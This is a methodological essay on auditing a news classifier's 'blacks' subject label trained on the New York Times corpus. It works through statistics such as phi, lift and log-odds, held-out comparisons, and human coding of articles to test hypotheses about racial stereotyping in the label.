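The second premise is broadly right, but a network needn't use every regularity in its data. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual training penalty encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The word "blacks" may be such a predictor. Bhargava and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the word's presence and the label, but they report it alongside a graph of yearly use and don't make clear whether they compared articles or years. If they compared articles, the word alone predicts much of the labelling, and police or court words can add less to the prediction. Evidence for the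 name hypothesis would then count somewhat against the settings hypothesis. Context could matter more in labelled articles that never use the word.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, about how the network combines its cues. In a simplified version, with name and context equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, the number z behind the score is:

z = b + n × name + c × context + m × name × context

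For an article that has the context but not the name, z is b + c, so the score rises above its starting level only if c is positive. A network could instead learn a c of zero and a positive m, so that police words count only in articles that name the group. Training favours this solution, because the Times published many crime stories that never got the label, and raising the score for police words alone increased the error on each of them.

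Still, c would be positive if, among articles that didn't name the group, crime stories had the label more often than other stories did. This is plausible, because a reporter might write "inner-city neighborhoods" and an indexer might take this to mean Black neighborhoods and apply the label. The story would then involve the group without naming it. The classifier can't distinguish it from a crime story that uses the same phrase but doesn't involve Black people, and the phrase would raise the scores of both stories.

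The audit's close reading does not settle whether c is positive. Bhargava and colleagues found that the highest-scoring articles from national outlets focused strongly on police, juries and lawsuits, but these included stories of violence against Black people, so the group and the setting appeared together. Settling the question requires articles about police, juries and lawsuits that are not about Black people.

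### Context as evidence

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that it is a fault, because human indexers use context too. They would recognise the BLM protest as a story about Black Americans from its circumstances, and a classifier that looked only for the group's name would miss it. A cue can also be useful without being a cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. Both depend on the moon and neither causes the other, but a person could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night.

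Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers on misleading correlations and found that researchers seldom judged them by cause and effect. Researchers instead asked whether a cue was relevant to the task, held up on new data, matched what a human would use, or caused harm. Police-related words meet some of these criteria as a cue for the label "blacks". An indexer might well use them as a hint, and they may have been a reliable one in the Times corpus. But they may be less reliable in articles from 2026, and a classifier that applies the label because a story is about crime repeats a stereotype, even if the label is often correct.

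*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, provides a stricter test. It considers reliance on background harmful when the background is enough to trigger a label without the object in the picture. The "blacks" label would fail this test if a crime story with no Black people in it crossed the threshold. Context can still support the label when Black people are in the story.

An auditor can also check whether the classifier gives a context too much weight. Take all the articles that share a context but don't name the group, have people judge which are about Black Americans, and calculate:

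excess = average score − share of articles about Black Americans

An excess near zero means the classifier gives the context about the right weight, and a clearly positive excess means it overstates the context's connection to the group. But even with no excess, most of the displayed labels can be wrong. If a quarter of the crime stories with a score of 0.25 are about Black Americans, a threshold of 0.2 labels all the stories with that score, and three out of four of those labels are wrong. The objection therefore supports using context to compute a score better than it supports showing the label to readers.

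### Choosing a standard

These checks depend on people who can judge whether an article is about Black Americans, and many scholars of indexing doubt that such judgements have a firm basis. Maron (1977), in *On indexing, retrieval and the meaning of about*, observed that indexers can't say precisely how they decide what a document is about. Hjørland (2016), in *Subject (of documents)*, recounts how Patrick Wilson tried several methods in 1968, such as finding the author's purpose or counting references to a concept, and concluded that a document's subject is indeterminate. Agreement among indexers doesn't solve the problem, since they may all follow the same bad principle.

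Hjørland rejects Wilson's conclusion but agrees that no label is neutral. Hjørland argues that a subject label makes some uses of a document easier and others harder, so the right label depends on the purpose of the collection. A library of feminist studies might index a book on Napoleon under the women of the period. By the same reasoning, an archive of Black-owned businesses should tag the bakery story, but a national newspaper might reasonably leave it untagged.

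For disputes of this kind, Jacobs and Wallach recommend stating which meaning one is measuring. Pew Research Center did so for its study of Obama's first year. It counted a story only if at least 25 percent of it was about African Americans and their race, and if it stated the race explicitly. A photograph or a name did not count. Out of 49,316 domestic stories, 643 qualified. The rule was workable but not neutral, and it made an exception for Obama. A story that gave him at least a quarter of its space qualified if it mentioned his race even once.

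Under Pew's rule, the astronomer's profile and the crime report don't qualify, because neither states anyone's race. A strict coder would also reject the protest story, because it doesn't contain the word "Black". Bhargava and colleagues judged their protest stories by what a lay person would expect, and by that standard all the stories deserved the label. The same low score would be correct under one standard and a false negative under the other. The bakery story is unclear even within Pew's rules. It fails the passage that requires a quarter of the story to be about the group "and their race", but meets another that requires only that a quarter be about an African American person or organisation.

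Some labels are wrong whichever standard the auditor chooses. A "blacks" label on the chess report or the report about anti-Asian hate is wrong under Pew's rule, a lay reader's expectations, and a rule that admits any story with a Black person in it. An auditor can count these errors separately, then report the disputed cases under each standard. Omitting the label from the astronomer story would be a false negative for an editor who wants to know how often the science pages feature Black scientists, but correct for a researcher counting stories about race.

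## What the training labels and word vectors show

Before running the classifier, an auditor can count how often the "blacks" label appears in the Times corpus, and which words and other labels appear with it. These counts show which rules would have led to low penalties in training, but not which of those rules the network learned.

### How often the label appears

The first statistic is label frequency:

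label frequency = articles with the label / all articles

Bhargava and colleagues found the label "blacks" on 22,332 articles, or 1.2 percent of the corpus, which made it the 52nd most common label. The related label "blacks (in US)" ranked 200th, with 9,317 articles (0.5 percent). The training data therefore had about 82 articles without the "blacks" label for every article with it.

Both the label and the word "blacks" became less common between 1987 and 2007. Indexers applied the label to about 1,090 articles a year on average, and since its use declined, most of the labelled articles probably come from the first half of the period. The label and the word may have declined because the Times covered Black people less, indexers preferred other tags, or reporters switched to "African-Americans". An auditor should divide each year's count by the number of articles in the corpus from that year.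 The corpus stops in June 2007, so raw counts would drop that year even if nothing else had changed.

Frequency also determined which groups got a label, and the Asian-related labels were too rare for the classifier's list of 600. Bhargava and colleagues don't give counts for these labels, but each must have had fewer articles than the label ranked 200th. Splitting a subject across several labels can also keep it off the list. If the 600th label had 1,000 articles, three Asian-related labels with 800 each would all miss the list, although a single combined label might make it.

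Without such a label, the classifier can't name the right group for an article about Asian Americans. If the article's "blacks" score crosses the threshold, readers may see the wrong group named instead.

### The word and the label

The phi coefficient measures how closely a word and a label go together across articles:

φ = (P(both) − P(word) × P(label)) / √(P(word) × (1 − P(word)) × P(label) × (1 − P(label)))

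P(both) is the share of articles that have both the word and the label. Phi is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they appear on exactly the same articles.

If the audit's correlation of 0.82 between the word "blacks" and the label is a phi across articles, and if the word was as common as the label (1.2 percent), the formula simplifies. With x as the share of articles containing the word that also have the label:

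0.82 = (x − 0.012) / (1 − 0.012), so x = 0.82

About 18,400 articles would then have both the word "blacks" and the label, some 4,000 would have only the word, and another 4,000 only the label. A program that applied the label whenever an article contained the word would have a precision and a recall of 82 percent, just short of the 85 percent that the Associated Press required of its own tags.

The assumption that the word and the label are equally frequent may be wrong, because Bhargava and colleagues don't report how many articles contain the word. If the word were far more common than the label, most articles containing it would lack the label, and phi would fall. A phi of 0.82 is possible only if the word appears in roughly 0.8 to 1.8 percent of articles, or between 15,000 and 33,000. Anyone with a copy of the corpus could check this with one search. A count above 33,000 would mean that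 the 0.82 can't be a correlation across articles, and such a count is plausible because newspapers often mention a group in stories that are not about it.

If the 0.82 is instead a correlation across years, it provides almost no information about individual articles, because the word and the label can both become less common over time even if they appear on different articles. Bhargava and colleagues describe the word's presence as "highly predictive" of the label, which fits a comparison of articles better. The reported significance level (p < 0.001) doesn't help distinguish the two interpretations, because a correlation of 0.82 would reach it with only 21 yearly points.

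Bhargava and colleagues also drew a word tree, a diagram that shows a word in its surrounding phrases. It confirmed that "blacks" in the corpus broadly refers to a group of people, so uses of the plural for chess pieces or paint are unlikely to explain much of its connection to the label.

### Labels that appear together

For a pair of labels, the basic statistic is conditional co-occurrence, the share of articles with one label that also have the other:

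P(discrimination | blacks) = articles with both labels / articles with "blacks"

If the audit's two figures are shares of the articles labeled "blacks", the 17.34 percent for "discrimination" is about 3,870 articles and the 8.85 percent for "racial relations" is about 1,980.

A share like this means little without the base rate, which is how common the other label is in the whole corpus. Lift takes the base rate into account:

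lift = P(discrimination | blacks) / P(discrimination)

A lift of 1 means that "discrimination" is as common on articles labeled "blacks" as on other articles. Many researchers report the logarithm of lift, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is 0 when lift is 1.

Bhargava and colleagues don't give the base rate of "discrimination", so the table uses four assumed values. The last column is the share of "discrimination" articles that would also have the "blacks" label.

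| Assumed base rate of "discrimination" | Lift | "Discrimination" articles with "blacks" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34.7 | 42% |
| 1% | 17.3 | 21% |
| 2% | 8.7 | 10% |
| 5% | 3.5 | 4% |

The two labels are associated at all of these rates, but the rate can determine whether the "blacks" label appears. If a classifier's only information were that an article was about discrimination, a well-fitted "blacks" score would equal the figure in the last column. At a base rate of 1 percent, the score would be 0.21, just above the threshold of 0.2. At 2 percent it would be 0.10, and the label would stay hidden unless other words in the article raised the score.

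The audit's wording also allows the opposite reading, that 17.34 percent of "discrimination" articles had the "blacks" label. The lift would then be 17.34 / 1.2 = 14.5, with no assumption needed because the base rate of "blacks" is known. But this reading would also mean that more than 90 percent of articles about racial relations lacked the "blacks" label, which is hard to believe of an American newspaper.

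Ranking labels by raw co-occurrence favours those that are common everywhere. "Politics and government" was among the five labels that most often appeared with "blacks", but if it was on 15 percent of all articles and 20 percent of "blacks" articles (invented figures), its lift would be only 20/15, or about 1.3. Ranking by lift instead favours rare labels. A label used on only one article would get a lift of 83, the highest possible, if that article was also labelled "blacks".

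"Blacks (in US)" is first on the audit's list of labels that appeared alongside "blacks". The overlap matters because training treated "blacks" as a wrong answer on every article labeled "blacks (in US)" but not "blacks". If the list runs from most to least frequent, at least 3,870 articles had both labels, since that many had "blacks" and "discrimination". That leaves up to about 5,450 articles that indexers had tagged as being about Black Americans but that trained the classifier to lower its "blacks" score.

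Computing lift for several groups also helps. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examined a large collection of captioned images and found that Black people appeared with crime words 51 percent more often than expected, a lift of 1.51. The figure was 57 percent for men and 206 percent for Middle Eastern people, so a study of Black people alone would have missed the strongest link. For the Times corpus, the equivalent comparison would be between the lift for "discrimination" and "blacks" and the lift for "discrimination" and each of the other group labels.

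### Words that set labelled articles apart

The words in the articles provide more detail than the labels. Bhargava and colleagues had the data to compare word use in 5,000 training articles with the label and 5,000 without, but they don't report a comparison.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed in *Fightin' Words* that word comparisons can easily mislead. They looked for words that separated Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion. When they subtracted one party's rate of using each word from the other's, common words such as "to" and "the" dominated the results. When they used ratios, obscure words ranked highest. The odds of a Republican saying "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby".

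Their solution has two parts. The first is a prior, a number of imaginary occurrences added to each word's count in both sets. The auditor makes this number proportional to how common the word is in general, which pulls the estimates for rare words towards no difference. The second is to divide the result by its uncertainty. For a word that occurs yA times among the nA words of the labelled articles and yB times among the nB words of the others, with a imaginary occurrences of the word and a₀ of all words together:

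log-odds = ln[(yA + a) / (nA + a₀ − yA − a)] − ln[(yB + a) / (nB + a₀ − yB − a)]

z = log-odds / √(1/(yA + a) + 1/(yB + a))

In an invented example, each set contains 3 million words and a₀ is 30,000. "Police" occurs 6,000 times in the labelled articles and 3,000 times in the others, so its a is 45. An unusual surname occurs four times in the labelled articles and never in the others, so its a is 0.02. The surname has a much larger log-odds (5.3, against 0.69 for "police"), but its z is only 0.75, against 31 for "police", so the z-scores correctly rank "police" first. They are still somewhat too large, because the formula treats every occurrence as separate evidence and one long crime report may use "police" thirty times. Counting articles instead of occurrences reduces this problem.

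Monroe and colleagues compared speeches on one topic at a time, and an auditor could do the same here. Among articles tagged "education and schools", for example, the auditor could check whether "police" is still more common in those with the "blacks" label. It would also help to separate articles about racism from the rest. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) made a similar separation when studying the emotions that current language models attribute to imaginary Black and white people in response to headlines. Even on headlines unrelated to race, the models gave the Black personas significantly more negative emotions in 80 of 92 comparisons, so the disparity did not depend on headlines about race or policing. If police words in the Times corpus were still more common in "blacks" articles with neither the "discrimination" nor the "racial relations" label, that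 would suggest that coverage of racism was not the only link between the label and the police.

### Single words that predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test for words that predict a label too well. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should give away the answer. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews than in hostile ones, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. Their test is:

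z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p is the share of those examples with a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word carried no information about the label. With three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3.

The argument doesn't transfer directly to topic labels. The word "African-American" should raise the probability of a label for Black Americans, and Gardner and colleagues note that some near-certain predictors are legitimate. An auditor of the "blacks" label can instead set p₀ to the base rate of 0.012 and treat a high z as a reason to ask whether the word belongs to the subject. In another invented example, if "police" appeared in 100,000 articles and 2 percent of them had the label, the lift would be only 1.7, but z would be 23. Gardner and colleagues' strict cut-off, which allows for testing 28,000 words at once,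 is about 5.

Such weak links can affect a trained model. Gardner and colleagues gave language models single words as input and compared words with high z-scores for a label to words with low ones. In models trained on a large set of sentence pairs, the high-scoring words, which included ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near", raised the label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points on average. With a training set about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats those words in a full text.

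More training data doesn't remove a skew of this kind. In their simplified account, there are two equally likely labels, and a person who builds a dataset throws out an example with a certain word and the "wrong" label with probability r. The share of the word's examples with the favoured label is then:

p = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the share is 67 percent regardless of the dataset's size. Hiring more people helps if their biases differ, but the Times indexers shared a vocabulary and probably a set of habits. In a corpus of 1.8 million articles, even trivial differences can have high z-scores, so an auditor should also look at lift to see whether a difference is large enough to matter.

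### What newspapers covered

Studies of news coverage help explain why the "blacks" label appears alongside discrimination, politics and schools. Bhargava and colleagues cite Carolyn Martindale's 1990 study of four major newspapers, among others, for the claim that coverage of Black Americans focused on criminality, victimhood and poverty. Martindale's figures for the Times, as given in Hoffmann's *Racial Stereotyping in the News* (1991), are more mixed. From the 1950s to the 1980s, the share of the paper's minority coverage about civil rights fell from 65 to 20 percent, while the share about everyday life, such as careers and community functions, rose from 29 to 68 percent. Stereotypic coverage rose from 6 to 12 percent, but this category included athletes and entertainers as well as antisocial behaviour.

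By these figures, crime stories were a small part of the Times's coverage of Black Americans when the corpus began, but they may have been a larger share of the articles labeled "blacks." An indexer following the rule of aboutness might tag a report on a civil rights lawsuit but not a profile of a Black accountant. The audit's 17.34 percent for "discrimination" is close to Martindale's 20 percent for civil rights, so there is no sign here that indexers applied the label disproportionately to civil rights stories. The comparison is loose, however, because the categories and decades differ.

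Hoffmann thought that newsroom routines produced much of the stereotyping. Reporters relied on police and elected officials as credible sources, and many didn't think to consult a Black professor unless the story was about African Americans. Such a routine would put Black people mainly into stories about race, even if nobody in the newsroom intended it. In a study that included four hundred daily newspapers, Hoffmann found that African Americans most often appeared in stories about crime or welfare, but conceded that critics could call the evidence anecdotal.

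Entman (1992), in *Blacks in the News*, found a similar pattern in the evening television news on four Chicago stations. Crime stories made Black people look more physically threatening than white people, and political stories made Black leaders look more demanding than comparable white leaders. So a political story can also carry a stereotype, which a list of companion labels such as "elections" would not reveal.

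*A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) covers the years after the corpus ends, using 441,321 articles that the Times and Fox News published from 2012 to 2022. Of its 25 topics, poverty was the one most associated with Black people, who were the subject of 50.7 percent of Fox's poverty articles. The share of articles about Black people that concern poverty could be far smaller. The topics also did not include police, courts or discrimination, so the ranking doesn't compare poverty with those subjects.

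In articles with a victim and a perpetrator, Ibrahim and colleagues found that when the victims were Black, the perpetrators were white in 92 percent of the Times articles and 76 percent of Fox's. They give reports on the killing of George Floyd as an example. A classifier trained on such coverage could link Black people to violence mainly through stories about violence against them. Language models assigned the topics, races and roles behind all these results, and five human coders agreed with the racial labels only 73 percent of the time. If the model that assigned topics and races associated poverty with Black people, it would have inflated the measured link between the two.

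### Associations in the word vectors

The classifier also learned from text that no Times indexer ever tagged, because its word vectors came from Google News. The usual measure of how close two word vectors are is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. To test for a stereotype, an auditor picks two lists of words and computes:

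association = average similarity to list A − average similarity to list B

The result for "blacks" is informative only next to the result for a comparable word, such as "whites".

A group's measured association depends on the word lists used. *Aligned but Blind* (2025), a study of racial bias in language models, has a list of guilt words, including "criminal" and "defendant", and a list of innocence words, including "acquitted" and "exonerated". Both lists are full of courtroom words. Even if the press mentioned a group mostly in court stories, the group's name could be equally close to both lists and so have an association of zero. To test the settings hypothesis, an auditor should compare the name's closeness to courtroom words with its closeness to words from an unrelated field, such as gardening.

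Words with several meanings are also hard to test. *Aligned but Blind* found that Llama 3 70B, a large language model, internally represented "black" sometimes as a race, sometimes as a colour, and sometimes as nothing recognisable. Word2vec has only one vector for each spelling, so its vector for "black" combines the word's uses for people, paint and chess pieces. "Blacks" is a better word to test because it is less ambiguous.

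*The news in black and white* (2025), a University of Johannesburg study, trained word2vec vectors on articles about COVID-19 vaccination from 76 South African news sources. It found a consistent racial bias in words about social and economic conditions. The results for health were weaker and mixed, and probably depended on the set of articles. A follow-up, *Tracing Bias to Its Sources*, trained ten sets of vectors on different samples of 27,140 articles to find out which outlets the bias came from. Both studies covered a narrow subject in one country, so they show that news text can produce racial associations, but not that the Google News vectors contain the same ones.

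A classifier can pick up such associations even where the tags don't support them. In the simplest design, the number z behind the score is:

z = b + w · (average of the article's word vectors)

If articles containing "blacks" usually have the label, training sets the weights w so that the vector of "blacks" raises the label's score. Words with similar vectors then raise it too, which may partly explain why "Hispanic" and "minorities" did so in the audit. Training can correct this effect if the corpus has many articles that contain the similar word but lack the label. If the word is rare in the corpus, training can correct little, and the score depends more on how the word was used in Google News articles.

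Bhargava and colleagues don't report any cosine similarities. An auditor could measure them using only the word vectors, without access to the Times corpus.

### Relabelling the articles

If the tags are inconsistent, one remedy is to assign them again. Mozzherina's *An approach to improving the classification* (2013) gives two reasons to expect errors in the Times corpus: indexers may have disagreed, and the vocabulary gained new tags over the twenty years. The method first finds the word stems most typical of each tag, using mutual information, which is a weighted average of PMI over the four combinations of tag and stem being present or absent:

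I = Σ P(tag, stem) × ln[P(tag, stem) / (P(tag) × P(stem))]

Mozzherina tested an algorithm that assigns new tags to any article containing none of the word stems typical of its existing tags. The test used about 90,000 articles, all from 2005, so it could not show how well the method corrects for changes in tagging between years such as 1988 and 2006.

This remedy could make the "blacks" label more consistent but also more dependent on stories about racism. The typical stems would probably include those of "black", "racial" and "discrimination". A story about a Black family's bakery that an indexer had tagged "blacks" might contain none of these stems, and the algorithm would then replace a correct tag.

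Relabelling is feasible on a large scale. Rayl and Sinha (2022) relabelled 27 million Thomson Reuters articles from 1996 to 2021 as related to debt or not, because journalists' original labels might be inconsistent after labelling standards changed. But whether an article is about Black Americans depends on the auditor's standard, so it is harder to agree on than whether an article concerns debt.

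A safer approach is to have people relabel a sample under a written rule. To find false positives, readers only need to check some of the 22,332 labelled articles. Missing labels are harder to find. If one in 200 unlabelled articles deserved the label, there would be about 9,200 of them, but readers would have to check 200 articles on average to find each one. Searching for likely words would speed this up but miss stories that don't use them.

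According to WashU Libraries, the corpus includes more than 650,000 article summaries written by library scientists. A summary usually keeps the focus of a story and drops passing mentions, so an auditor could speed up the search for missing labels by starting with unlabeled articles whose summaries mention Black people. The summaries are not fully independent evidence, though, because their writers may have shared the indexers' view of what mattered in a story.

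### Rechecking the counts

Most of these checks require Sandhaus's corpus, which its distributor has withdrawn without giving a reason in its catalogue. Researchers who already have a copy may still be able to repeat the counts, but others can no longer get one from the distributor. Models trained on the corpus, such as those in MIT News Classify, are still available, so people can apply the Times labels to new articles without being able to inspect the articles the models were trained on.

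Bhargava and colleagues could resolve most of the uncertainty about their figures without sharing any articles. They could publish four counts for each pair of labels, or for the word "blacks" and its label: articles with both, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. Anyone could then calculate phi, lift and the co-occurrence in both directions.

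## Comparing scores on articles the classifier has not seen

Word and label counts from the Times corpus show what the classifier could have learned. An auditor has to run the classifier, preferably on articles it did not train on, to find out what it actually learned. A network can partly memorise its training articles, so its scores on them may look better than its scores on new ones.

Bhargava and colleagues ran the classifier on four sets of articles and stated beforehand what they expected of each.

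| Set | Articles | In the training data? | Expected "blacks" scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times articles with the label | 5,000 | Yes | Most articles above 0.2 |
| Times articles without the label | 5,000 | Yes | Low |
| Black US media, April 2023 | 437 | No | Second most articles above 0.2 |
| National US outlets, April 2023 | 8,163 | No | Spread much as in the training data |

Only the two sets from April 2023 are held out.

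The observed order is only partly known, because the audit shows the scores as box plots and gives no medians or counts above the threshold. As expected, few of the Times articles that indexers had left unlabelled scored highly. Unexpectedly, among the articles that scored above 0.2, those from Black outlets had lower scores than those in any other set, including the unlabelled Times articles.

Bhargava and colleagues treat the high scorers among the unlabelled Times articles as false positives, but some of those scores may be correct. Up to about 5,450 articles in the corpus had the label "blacks (in US)" but not "blacks", and a random sample of 5,000 unlabelled articles would include up to 15 of them. A high score for one of these would ordinarily count as correct.

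The audit also had no held-out Times articles from the period of the corpus. The labelled Times articles differ from the Black media articles in three ways: the classifier had seen them, they are at least fifteen years older, and they come from a different kind of outlet. Times articles from the second half of 2007 would have helped, because they were published too late to be in the corpus but use nearly the same language.

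At least 20 Black media articles must have scored above the threshold, because Bhargava and colleagues drew 20 such articles from each set to study which words drove the scores. That is at least 4.6 percent of the 437, compared with the 1.2 percent of Times articles that indexers gave the label. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since a threshold as low as 0.2 may assign the label more often than indexers would. Still, the low scores of articles from Black outlets don't mean that the label was rare there.

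### The 25 highest-scoring articles

Scores don't show what the articles were about, so the team read the 25 articles with the highest "blacks" scores in each set. One researcher summarized each article, noted its type, judged whether it presented a Black person or community, recorded whether it used "black" or "blacks", and copied key quotations.

The top articles from the labelled Times set and the national outlets were mostly about police, juries and lawsuits, and racism and discrimination came up repeatedly. Some were about diversity within police forces, and others about violence against particular Black people. The top unlabelled Times articles covered a wider range of subjects, most often history and educational institutions. The top articles from Black media were also varied, with fewer about policing and more about individuals and systemic harms.

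The classifier was also less certain about the top 25 articles from Black media than about the top 25 from the other sets, but the sets' sizes could produce that difference on their own. The top 25 are the highest-scoring 5.7 percent of the 437 Black media articles, but only the highest 0.3 percent of a set of 8,163. Even if both sets had the same spread of scores, the top 25 from the smaller one would score lower. Comparing equal percentages, such as the top 5 percent of each set, would avoid this problem.

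Reading only the highest-scoring articles also leaves out the articles the classifier should have labeled but didn't, and those it labeled with scores near the threshold. The label could be wrong for most articles that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 even if it is correct for every article about a police shooting in the top 25.

Bhargava and colleagues noted whether each article presented Black people and whether it used "black" or "blacks", but they did not publish totals. These notes would help separate the name hypothesis from the members hypothesis. If an article presented Black people and scored high without using either word, that would be evidence against the idea that the label responds only to a name.

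### The hand-picked stories

The team then chose eight newer articles on subjects where they suspected errors, and reported results for six.

Two of the six articles were about anti-Asian discrimination during the COVID-19 pandemic. A CNN story received a "blacks" score of 0.04, and the classifier labelled it as health coverage. A Fox News story scored 0.35, so a tool with a threshold of 0.2 would have labelled it "blacks". Bhargava and colleagues attribute the Fox News score mainly to the word "racism" and conclude that the classifier treats the word as a sign of the label, regardless of who the racism targets. They don't say whether the CNN story also used the word. If it did, something else must explain much of the difference between the scores.

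The other four articles were about the Black Lives Matter movement, two from CNN and two from Fox News. Three scored between 0.65 and 0.77, with "Black" as the strongest predictor. The fourth, a Fox News story about the movement's fundraising, scored 0.02. The researchers attribute this to the story mostly using the acronym "BLM", which is plausible because the corpus ends before the movement began. But a story about a charity's finances may also score low however it names the charity. Scoring the story again with the acronym written out would help distinguish the two explanations.

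In a summary for Media Cloud, Savage turned this one article into a general finding, writing that stories referring only to "BLM" "were missed entirely". The audit's figures can't support a general rate of any kind. Suppose the four stories were a random sample of coverage of the movement, and p is the share of such coverage that gets the label. The lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval is the value of p at which three or more hits in four would have a probability of only 2.5 percent:

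4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, so p = 0.19

The upper end is the value at which three or fewer hits would be that unlikely:

1 − p⁴ = 0.025, so p = 0.99

The classifier might therefore label anywhere from a fifth of such stories to nearly all of them. Even this interval overstates the precision of the estimate, because the researchers picked the stories by hand while looking for errors. Estimating a true rate near 75 percent to within 5 percentage points would take about 290 randomly chosen stories.

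One of the six articles, a story about anti-Asian hate, crossed the threshold and received a label that is wrong by any reasonable standard. This shows that the classifier can make such errors, but not that they are common.

### Why Black outlets scored low

Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the low scores from Black media reflect "alignment drift" between the classifier's training text and the way writers at those outlets write. The passage of time alone can't explain the low scores, because the national articles come from the same month and scored higher. The language would have to differ between kinds of outlet.

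Such a difference already existed while the Times corpus was growing. *Racial Politics and News Media Coverage of Black Resistance to Police Violence* (Gaede and Oliver, 2026) compared the Times with two Black newspapers, the New York Amsterdam News and the New York Beacon, on protests over four cases of police violence from 1997 to 2000. In 125 articles, the Times quoted police more and used more words for partisan politics and anger, while the Black newspapers used more words for brutality, justice, community and the history of the movement. A classifier trained on the Times would have learned the Times's way of covering these protests, and might give lower-confidence scores to Amsterdam News articles about the same events. However, the study covers only protests, which are a small part of what either kind of newspaper prints.

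Other evidence on wording suggests the opposite. Researchers at the City University of New York (CUNY) studied nearly 100 Black-owned outlets from March 2020 to May 2021, according to the Center for Community Media's *New Report Shows Black Media's Critical Role in Covering Issues*, and nearly 180,000 articles, according to Nieman Lab. In the Center's *Centering the Community*, "Black" was among the 100 most frequent words in Black media's coverage of COVID-19, health and Donald Trump, but not among the 100 most frequent in mainstream coverage of those topics. Since "Black" was the strongest predictor in the three high-scoring Black Lives Matter stories, more frequent use of it should raise the scores of Black outlets.

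The plural noun "blacks" may explain the apparent conflict. It was the word most closely associated with the label in the corpus, but the National Association of Black Journalists rejects it, and writers at Black outlets probably seldom use it. An article could say "Black families" ten times without containing it. But national outlets had also moved away from "blacks" by 2023, so this explains the gap only if they still used the word more often than Black outlets did.

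CUNY's figures count against another possible explanation, that Black outlets cover different subjects and write less about race than an outsider might expect. Black media mentioned racism nearly three times as often as mainstream media. Breonna Taylor, whom police killed in Louisville, appeared in 2.58 percent of all Black media articles, a larger share than George Floyd had in mainstream media (2.37 percent). In pandemic coverage, 6.29 percent of Black media articles mentioned racism in health care or the unequal effect on Black people, compared with 1.18 percent in mainstream media. The Center for Community Media's *Connecting Us to the Historical Fight for Justice* adds that "lynching", "Jim Crow" and "poverty" were among the most frequent words in Black media's stories about mass incarceration, but not in mainstream media's.

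CUNY counted articles that matched search terms, so a passing mention of racism counted as much as a whole investigation. Its study also covered the largest protests over race in decades. On June 14, 2020, 68 percent of Black media's stories mentioned racism, three times the average for the whole study. The audit's 437 articles all come from April 2023, so their mix of subjects depends heavily on that month's news and may be very different from the mix in CUNY's study.

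The simplest explanation is that the label means "about Black people", not "of interest to Black readers". Bhargava and colleagues assembled their set by outlet, from a list of news sources that mainly serve Black communities. The list was probably the Center for Community Media's *Black Media Map* or the directory behind it. These outlets also print recipes, match reports and city council news, which, like the bakery story, should mostly score low if the label depends on what an article is about.

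This explains why many articles from Black outlets would fall below the threshold, but the audit's surprise concerned the ones above it. They could have lower scores on average precisely because more of them crossed. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 articles from national outlets cross the threshold, each with a score of 0.6. In Black outlets, suppose that 10 cross with the same score, and another 40 that mention Black people only in passing cross with 0.25. The average score above the threshold is 0.6 for national outlets. For Black outlets it is:

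(10 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.25) / 50 = 0.32

The Black outlets would then have lower scores and five times as many labels. Readers could check for this if Bhargava and colleagues published the number of articles scoring above 0.2 in each set. Without those counts, the result is weak evidence that the classifier misreads the Black press, because ordinary differences between outlets could produce it.

A better test would compare the Times and Black newspapers in late 2007 and in a recent year, using only articles that readers have judged to be about Black people. If Black newspapers already scored lower in 2007, the cause would be a lasting difference in how the outlets write. If the gap appeared only in the recent year, the outlets must have changed differently since the corpus ended.

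### Having people code the articles

All of this requires people to read articles and record what is in them, which researchers call coding. Coders should record separately whether an article mentions Black people, whether it focuses on them, and whether it discusses racism (and against whom). Since an article can't focus on people it doesn't mention, the yes-or-no answers can combine in six ways, and comparing the average score for each combination tests the hypotheses about the label. For example, high scores for articles that discuss racism but don't mention Black people would support the racism hypothesis. High scores for articles that mention Black people but neither focus on them nor discuss racism would support the name or members hypothesis.

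Several people, including some Black readers, should read each article without seeing its score. None of the researchers who ran the audit identifies as Black American. They name this as a limitation and say they sought feedback from Black researchers and newspaper editors. A Black reader might recognise from a neighbourhood, a church or a historical reference that a story is about Black people, while another reader sees only a local dispute. If Black and other readers disagree systematically, an auditor should report the results under each group's judgements, because a majority vote could hide the disagreement.

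The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. It can be low even when agreement is high, if nearly all the answers are the same. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) had two people judge whether 100 Reddit comments were relevant to age. They agreed on 98 percent, but kappa was 0 because almost every comment was relevant, so chance would have produced the same agreement. A random sample of news would have the same problem, because almost every article would be irrelevant to the "blacks" label.

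Sampling by score avoids this and saves reading time. The coders read all the articles above the threshold and a random sample of those below it, and then scale up the results. In this invented example, they have the audit's 8,163 national articles:

| Score | Articles | Read | About Black people | Estimated total about Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 120 | 120 | 84 | 84 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 50 |
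| Below 0.05 | 7,543 | 400 | 2 | 38 |

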